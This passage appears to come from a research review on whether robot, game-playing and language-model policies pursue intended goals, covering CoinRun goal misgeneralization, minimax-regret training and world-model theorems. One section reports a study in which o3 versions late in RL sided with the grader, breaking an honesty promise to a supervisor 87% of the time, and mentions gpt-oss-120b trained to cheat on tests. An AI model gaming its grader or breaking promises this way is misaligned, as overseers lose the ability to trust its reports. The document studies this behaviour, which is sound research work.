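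*Chain of World* (2026) directly measures how much performance drops when the room is new. In room D, its method completes an average of 4.47 instructions when training includes that room and 4.21 when it doesn't, a gap of about a quarter of an instruction. Leaving out room D also removes about a quarter of the recordings, which may account for part of the gap.

These scores are good evidence that policies can do familiar tasks in a somewhat different room. An arm that simply repeated an old reach would often miss a drawer handle that had moved, whereas new textures, like the changed backgrounds in LIBERO-Plus, leave the correct action the same. However, the policy has already seen every fixture in three positions, and the blocks start where they usually do. When Jiang and colleagues varied the blocks' positions, X-VLA completed about one instruction fewer per chain.

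The variety of CALVIN's data may also help. *CounterAlign* (2026) adds training examples meant to keep the robot's actions consistent with its instructions, but on CALVIN this raised π0.5's average only from 3.93 to 4.03. The paper attributes the small gain to CALVIN's data, which have about six times as many recorded steps per task as LIBERO's and cover more varied situations.

### Unfamiliar games

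Video games allow larger changes of environment. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) presents DeepMind's XLand, a space of computer-generated 3D worlds and multiplayer games. Agents trained there with RL did well on many held-out tasks and failed completely on only a small percentage, which were also impossible for humans. However, the held-out tasks came from the same space as the training tasks.

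Commercial games by different studios have less in common. SIMA 2, an agent built on Google DeepMind's Gemini model, receives an instruction, watches the screen, and operates a keyboard and mouse. It learned first from human play in ten environments, seven of them commercial games, and then through RL. In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team tested it in two games it had not trained on: ASKA, a Viking survival game, and Minecraft.

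SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than that of its predecessor, SIMA 1, in both games. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 had 15 different starting situations per category, so this count does not measure its reliability.

The researchers also recruited people who played video games but had never tried Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, they completed about 19% of the sampled Minecraft tasks and 32% of the sampled ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team describes the agent as approaching that level but warns against a close comparison. People more often ran out of time, whereas the agent failed because it explored poorly.

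Gemini's general knowledge was not enough to play these games. Without training on gameplay, the small version of Gemini completed 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments and a larger version completed 7.0%. But that knowledge probably helped in Minecraft, which people have written a lot about online. ASKA is a stricter test because it became available only in June 2024.

A third unfamiliar game, The Gunk, gives the player a suction tool unlike anything in the training games. SIMA 2 inferred from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen that it had to hold down the left mouse button. This is hard to explain as reuse of a training trajectory, since no training trajectory included this tool. However, a person guided the agent through the game with instructions, so the test shows little about its ability to plan.

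More recent results are mixed. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that game-playing agents often advance toward the objective without reaching it, even when the game pauses while they compute their next move. *Odysseus* (2026) trained a vision-language model on five levels of Super Mario Land. The model showed signs of generalizing to the game's other levels and to all 32 levels of a different game, Super Mario Bros.

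The Mario result is evidence that the model's skills carry over, but it is weak evidence about which goal the model pursues. Mario levels almost always run from left to right, so a policy that had learned to reach the end of the level would usually act the same way as one that had learned to keep moving right.

### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated two such goals in CoinRun, a game where the agent starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. They trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, always placing the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

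The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

Training on varied levels had taught the agents to cope with new obstacles, but not that the coin was the goal. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made agents go for it far more reliably in the test, and randomizing more levels helped further. A few examples can therefore make a large difference if they separate two goals that otherwise coincide.

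The agents had learned to move right rather than to reach the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, agents went straight through it in all 114 trials in which they reached it. The agent's critic, however, gave its highest values just before the wall, and adding a coin did not noticeably change those values. The policy and its critic had thus learned different substitutes for the same goal.

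Agents in two maze variants learned other substitute goals. A simulated mouse trained to find cheese in the upper right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another mouse, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of trials. Its training was equally consistent with seeking yellow things and seeking lines, so either choice could be wrong only relative to what the designers intended.

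### What this means for policies that take commands

The CoinRun agent was an ordinary policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, trained to collect reward, that took no goal as input. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a policy commanded to fetch the coin would ignore the command, and its numbers don't apply to such policies.

The ambiguity in the training carries over to outcome-conditioned policies. Adding the command "get the coin" to every level would not help, because a command that never changes gives the policy no information. Commanding different targets in the same level would help, since always moving right would often fail. But if each target had its own usual place, the policy could still learn to go to that place rather than to the target. The π models in the earlier tests went to where the requested object used to be, so a policy can respond to the words of a command and still misgeneralize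 its goal.

CoinRun also complicates the distinction between flexible pursuit and trajectory reuse. The agent adapted its actions well enough to get past obstacles in levels it had never seen, so it wasn't replaying a recorded run, but it was pursuing the wrong outcome.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to distinguish this from incompetence. It compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$. Either the policy is an agent pursuing some goal $R$, or it is a "device" that follows fixed rules without a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the intended reward is low but, on average,

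$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau), \qquad p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,p(R).$$

In a test on artificial paths through a small grid, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that an agent had produced a path leading efficiently to the goal's old position. The probability was 6.7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a familiar route. The definition separates these clear cases correctly, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

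### Losing a goal or never having had it

The CoinRun agent probably never had the right goal, even in training. The test levels differed from the training levels only in the position of the coin, so the surroundings can't have made the agent lose its goal, although the term "misgeneralization" may suggest that this happened.

To tell these cases apart in general, a tester has to run two tests. The first separates the goal from its usual companions in a familiar place, and the second changes the surroundings:

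| What went wrong | Familiar place, with the target moved or the command changed | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| The policy lost competence | Goes for the right target | Goes for the right target but can't complete the task |
| The policy lost the goal | Goes for the right target | Competently does something else |
| The policy never had the goal | Competently does something else | Competently does something else |

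Many of the robot failures in LIBERO belong in the last row, because they occurred in familiar scenes. Clear examples of a lost goal are harder to find. SIMA 1 had learned about campfires in its training games but had trouble finding one in ASKA, where they look different. The agent may have failed to connect the word with the object, but that result alone doesn't show whether it was competently doing something else. The overall scores on CALVIN don't show this either, because they count successes and don't record what the robot did when it failed.

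*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence that CoinRun agents never had the goal of reaching the coin. In its experiments, an agent handed control to an expert whenever it was uncertain which action to take. The agent rarely asked for help when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. It asked mostly at the far wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random times worked better than asking when uncertain.

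Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper programs on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. One received the game's image and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the image. It called the expert mainly near ledges, and less often when the coin was present than when it was absent. They conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin at all.

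This evidence is indirect, because the second program might have failed to use available information. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have. The coin may therefore have weakly influenced some agents, though not enough to guide them.

### Finding the levels that separate two goals

If rare levels with a misplaced coin can teach the right goal, a training method could look for such levels and use them more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalize this idea. They compare the true goal $R$ with a *proxy goal* $\tilde R$, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually is. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under goal $R$. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that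 is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. Moving the cheese elsewhere usually makes the maze *distinguishing*, because a mouse can then score perfectly on the proxy goal while scoring badly on the true one.

Ordinary RL maximizes the average return over training levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels are distinguishing, meaning that going to the corner differs from pursuing the intended goal. A mouse that always goes to the corner then falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best may produce that mouse. If it later faces levels that are nearly all distinguishing, it may miss almost all of the available return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general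 version of this result, which establishes only that misgeneralization is possible.

Their alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

In *minimax-regret training*, an adversary chooses levels where the policy's regret is high, and the policy learns to reduce it. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner. Regret is a better target than low return because an adversary seeking low returns could choose unsolvable mazes. Unsolvable mazes have zero regret, since no policy could do better on them.

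The guarantee holds because a policy that sees the whole level can in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, however rare that level was in the original training data.

In practice, the adversary has to find the levels and estimate their regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversaries in three mazes. One stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them, and the other also makes edited copies of them. The three tasks were to find cheese that was usually in a corner, to find cheese that was usually on a dish, and to collect keys for opening chests.

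With ordinary training, agents misgeneralized in the corner and chest tasks until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that helped in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. With regret-based training, all the mice in the corner task generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, which edited levels and calculated regret exactly, was robust in all three tasks even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

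Calculating regret exactly required a program that could solve each maze. A more practical method estimated it by comparing the policy's latest return with the best it had achieved in that level. In the chest task, the mouse rarely earned a high return by chance in a distinguishing level, so this method underestimated the best possible return. Editing levels based on these estimates worked worse than ordinary training. Replay also can't help if distinguishing levels never occur, but edits that created such levels did help.

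The method assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. This is easy to ensure for the mouse, because designers can reward reaching the cheese wherever it lies. It is harder when designers have not decided what they want in an unusual situation, or when the program that assigns rewards makes mistakes there.

### A language model in changing grids

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can receive its goal in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B text mazes and told it which square to reach. It made the best possible move 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% on 15×15 grids. It always made the best move in grids without inner walls, but did so only 66.6% of the time in the most maze-like ones.

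This gradual decline looks like a loss of competence, which fits the earlier evidence that the model often misjudged the layout. A model that had only learned to favor one corner would have done much worse on the rotated mazes than this one did.

The researchers then added other objects. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every trial. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of trials. In these grids, 75% of its wrong moves went toward the key, compared with the roughly half expected if its errors were unrelated to the key.

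Langosco and colleagues had seen a more extreme version of this in an agent trained in mazes where keys were scarce and only opening chests earned reward. In mazes with more keys than chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The key distracted GPT-OSS-20B, but the model still almost always reached the commanded square, so it hadn't lost its goal.

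The model was less reliable when two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key. It picked up the key in 67% of trials. It reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% in the same grids without the key. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the preference for the key is consistent with the other tests.

### The user's wishes or the grader's score

A language model can also learn a goal that competes with the user's commands and is harder to notice than a key. During RL, an automated *grader* scores the model's answers. If the grader usually rewards what the user wants, a model that aims to serve the user and one that aims for a high score will behave alike, just as aiming for the coin and aiming for the right-hand wall led to the same behavior in CoinRun.

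In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated what the grader rewards from what users want by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite, while the other copy's documents swapped those preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the models couldn't imitate an example.

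The difference $r_1-r_2$ is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the users, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rates at which the first and second copies use the style. Describing only the grader's preference would not have worked, because a model could reasonably infer that users want the same thing. The researchers put the information in training documents instead of the prompt because models sometimes recognize a conflict in the prompt as a test.

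The method was tested on three versions of the model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each version was trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership:

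| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly sided with the grader during the run, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. Its behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 percentage points.

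These results apply to the tasks tested and to versions of o3 without safety training. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some feature of the documents made one party more persuasive. But the late version was clearly able to behave either way, so it didn't break its promises for lack of ability. The comparison over time shows that a model's goal can also shift during training, before anyone puts it in a new environment.

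More varied training might not correct this. The CoinRun agent loses reward when the coin is moved from its usual place, but a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgments scores well on every training task, including those where the grader is wrong. Minimax-regret training would have the same problem if the grader supplied the rewards, because a policy that always satisfied the grader would have no regret for the adversary to find.

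## What does success on many new goals prove about a policy?

A maze with 1,000 states has 999,000 pairs of a start state and a different goal state. Suppose a policy trains on 1% of these pairs and then solves most of the others. The policy can't be a plain table that stores an answer for each training pair, because such a table has no entries for the other 99%.

This argument depends more on limited data than on limited memory. With four moves, a table of the right move for every state and goal takes about 250 kilobytes, so even a small network could hold it, but training didn't supply most of the entries. In richer environments, memory matters too. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* points out that an infinite table could imitate an agent in any situation, but real models have limited memory. They can store only a small pool of responses, which isn't enough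 where the best action can't be interpolated from them.

The tester has to count the training pairs after relabelling. A run through 20 different states contains 190 pairs of an earlier and a later state, so about fifty such runs are enough to supply the 1%. The test also needs a time limit, because a policy that moves at random will eventually reach any goal if every place in the maze is reachable from every other.

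### A few fragments and a good rule

Even a policy that passes this test quickly may rely on a small set of stored routes. Suppose it has one route from every other state to a central hall and one from the hall to every other state. These 1,998 routes cover all 999,000 pairs of start and goal if the policy always goes to the hall first and then takes the route to the goal. Nearly every full journey is new, but the policy goes through the hall even when the goal is next door, and it has no other route if someone locks the hall.

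Something similar could explain why the robot arm that Wang, Wu and colleagues trained on 16 of 64 tasks succeeded in most trials on the other 48. A table of whole tasks would have no entries for those 48, but the tasks combine only twelve objects, containers and buttons in total, so the arm may have learned twelve skills and a rule for reading the instruction.

### A theorem about longer goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions:

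- *Environment.* It has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities. Every state is reachable from every other, and the agent sees the complete state.
- *Policy.* It maps the history so far and a goal to an action, without randomness.
- *Goals.* A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. It can also offer a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of subgoals in the longest one.
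- *Competence.* For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

Let $p$ be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. If $n$ is greater than 1, the policy determines an estimate $\hat p$ with

$$|\hat p-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. The estimates for all transitions form a *world model*, which is enough to simulate the environment. Anyone who can give the policy goals and observe its choices can recover this model without looking inside the network.

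### Betting on a sticky door

The proof has the agent bet on what will happen. Suppose a door in the household robot's home opens on 70% of pushes and then swings shut again. The robot has learned this, but we don't know it. We tell the robot to press either a green or a red button, then push the door ten times. It succeeds if it pressed green and the door opens at most $k$ times, or if it pressed red and the door opens more than $k$ times.

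| $k$ | Chance of success after green | Chance of success after red | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

As we raise $k$, a perfect agent switches from red to green at 7, which suggests that the door opens about seven times in ten. We learn this from the button presses alone, without watching any pushes. An agent with $\delta = 0.2$ must also switch at 7, because the worse bet would lower its chance of success too much. With $\delta = 0.5$ it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is less precise. Each push adds two subgoals and the button adds one, so these goals have a depth of 21.

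All the information about the door is in the robot's first choice. Its route back to the door between pushes doesn't matter, because these goals have no time limit and the robot could wander at random until it happened to push the door again. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the proof's core goals do not require the agent to move around intelligently.

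### Why one step is not enough

Richens and colleagues also prove that it may be impossible to infer any transition probability from the choices of an agent that looks only one step ahead. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. Told to open either of two doors with one push, it picks the same door whether their chances of opening are 70% and 60% or 7% and 6%. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal and compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. Repeated pushes remove this ambiguity because the agent has to compare the door's chance of opening with a fraction that the tester picks.

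This limits what we can conclude from the maze. Reaching a place is a goal of depth one, however long the walk, and the theorem gives no useful bound at that depth. For example, the policy that always goes through the hall reaches every goal but needs no information about doors outside its stored routes. A policy could therefore succeed on all 999,000 pairs without encoding most of the map.

### How far real policies meet the assumptions

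Richens and colleagues tested their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. All of the agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. But with goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. For comparison, the probabilities themselves averaged at least 0.2, because each action had at most five possible outcomes.

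This is good evidence that the procedure works even when agents are somewhat incompetent. But each of these agents built an explicit model and planned with it, so the result isn't evidence that policies trained by imitation contain world models.

Robots violate most of the assumptions. They can't see inside a closed drawer, a broken plate stays broken, and people move the furniture. Many VLAs also start each movement from random noise. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Cifuentes extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and to policies that choose at random, if $\delta$ is below 1/2. This limit makes sense because an agent that picks green or red by a coin toss always has at least half the best chance of success, even if it knows nothing about the door. Cifuentes also needs far fewer kinds of goal. "More than seven of ten" covers 56 sequences of results, whereas the new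 proof uses goals that cover only two. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, by Goyal and Yadav, covers partly hidden environments that return to a starting point after each episode.

The competence condition is harder to relax. If a robot always fails at even one feasible task, $\delta = 1$ and the bound is infinite, and several of the robots described earlier scored zero on feasible tasks. Lawson and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on BYOL-γ, cite the theorem as a reason to make a policy's representations reflect the environment's dynamics. That is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't apply to the plain cloning policies they set out to improve, because those policies are not general enough. A policy that fails the condition may still have an accurate world model but plan badly.

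Even if a policy met every condition, Richens and colleagues stress, the theorem would show only that the policy encodes a model, not that it uses the model to plan. A huge table listing the right bet for every goal would encode the same probabilities. To rule out such a table and conclude that the policy pursues goals rather than looking up stored answers, we still need the counting argument or an audit of the training data.

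The recovered model also describes the environment as it was before any change. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp and a fan together. A robot can use the switch for any goal without knowing whether the fan gets its power through the lamp. It needs to know this only if someone removes the bulb. So even a policy that could handle every goal in the familiar house might push against the kitchen door after someone shuts it.

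### Remixing or rote recall

Ai and colleagues concede that π0.7 may succeed broadly mainly by "remixing" skills from other situations, which they consider the essence of compositional generalization. In their view, it makes little practical difference whether a behavior is truly new or a new combination of familiar parts, since the user gets the task done without collecting new data. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says in a story carried by BusinessGhana that once a model can remix skills, its capabilities grow more than linearly with the amount of data. The π0.7 experiments show that varied data helps with new tasks, but they don't measure that rate of growth.

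*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou et al.) takes failures after small changes as evidence of rote recall. In an example that bears directly on remixing, a robot could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but it consistently failed when a single instruction asked for both. *LIBERO-PRO* says that the robot replayed parts of familiar trajectories, and concludes that the models depend on "memorized action fragments". It gives no trial counts for this example, and turning on a stove that already has a bowl on it differs slightly from the task the robot had learned. Still, if the robot could do each step reliably, ordinary errors in the separate steps should not make it fail every time.

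Much of the apparent factual conflict arises because the two groups tested different models. Zhou and colleagues tested versions of OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 trained on LIBERO's narrow set of tasks. π0.7 had far more varied data and no fine-tuning for particular tasks, and Ai and colleagues report that it generalizes much better than π0.5. Both groups could be right about the models they studied. Two factual questions remain open: how closely π0.7's training data resemble its test tasks, and how well it would do on the *LIBERO-PRO* tests, which did not include it.

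The remaining disagreement is largely about words. Both groups describe policies that reuse familiar pieces, which one calls composition and the other calls memorization. But in the stove example, the robot had both pieces and didn't join them, so Ai and colleagues would have no reason to count it as compositional generalization. Both groups could accept a test of whether the policy selects different pieces when the command or the scene requires them.

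How a policy selects its pieces also matters to the user. The maze policy recombines its stored routes perfectly, but it fails when someone locks the hall. A policy that selected routes by where they lead could go around. Ai and colleagues' practical argument therefore holds only where the policy's way of selecting pieces still works.

### Which goal does the policy have?

Rajcic and Søgaard would not accept even perfect results on such tests as proof of a particular goal. They describe a goal as a list of propositions, $S = \{p_1,\dots,p_n\}$, and ask how an observer could distinguish it from the more detailed goal $S' = \{p_1,\dots,p_{n+1}\}$. When a robot fetches the milk, its goal may be milk, milk in a carton, or milk in a carton on this particular table. If every test used a carton on this table, all three descriptions fit its behavior.

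We know from a command what the user asked for, but not which feature of the outcome the policy responds to. Beliefs add to the ambiguity. When an arm reaches for where the milk used to be, we can say that it is directed towards that place, or that it is directed towards the milk and has misjudged where the milk is. Behaviour is even harder to interpret when other agents are involved. In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, two mice compete for cheese, and a mouse that moves away from it may have lost the scent or may be bluffing.

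Perhaps we could look for the goal inside the network. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks to sort points into classes, each on one of two tasks, then trained another network to identify each one's task from its weights. It did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, but the result is weak evidence for that. Very different weights can produce the same behavior, and these networks don't pursue anything in an environment. A network's internal activity may be more informative than its weights. Arghal and colleagues used it to reconstruct a language model's rough map of a maze.

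The theorem of Richens and colleagues recovers the environment from the goal and the policy, so it doesn't identify the goal either. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers the goal from the policy and the environment, but Richens and colleagues note that it can fully determine a reward function only from optimal behavior in several environments.

The best reply to the objection may be to treat a goal as a hypothesis and judge it by how well it predicts what the policy will do after a new intervention. Kenton and colleagues' criterion is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. We also ask which goal predicts the adaptation.

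When the arm reaches for the milk's old place, we can test what it is directed towards by letting it close its gripper on nothing while the milk is in plain view. If it is directed towards the milk and has made a mistake, it should correct itself and reach again. If it is directed towards the old place, it should carry on as though it had the milk. Before the trial, we write down both predictions, along with the prediction of a hypothesis that involves no goal, such as that the policy replays the nearest training trajectory. We can also pour the milk into a jug to test whether the arm's behaviour depends on the carton.

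There will always be a more detailed description of the policy that we haven't tested. But choosing between two descriptions changes what we should expect only if they predict different actions in some situation that could arise, and that situation is a possible test.

If we accept this reply, we can no longer claim that behavior reveals one true goal. The reply is consistent with Rajcic and Søgaard's view that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, and that several descriptions may be equally valid if each predicts well. We can still check which description predicted more trials correctly, and that record is more useful for deciding whether to trust a robot in a new kitchen than a final answer about what it "really" wants. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply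 the measures in suitable settings.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides an agent's behavior and derive bounds on what an observer can predict about the agent in environments where no one has seen it act. They describe these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behavior alone. An observer who correctly predicted every trial in one house by attributing a goal to the robot may therefore be unable to predict some of its actions in the next house.
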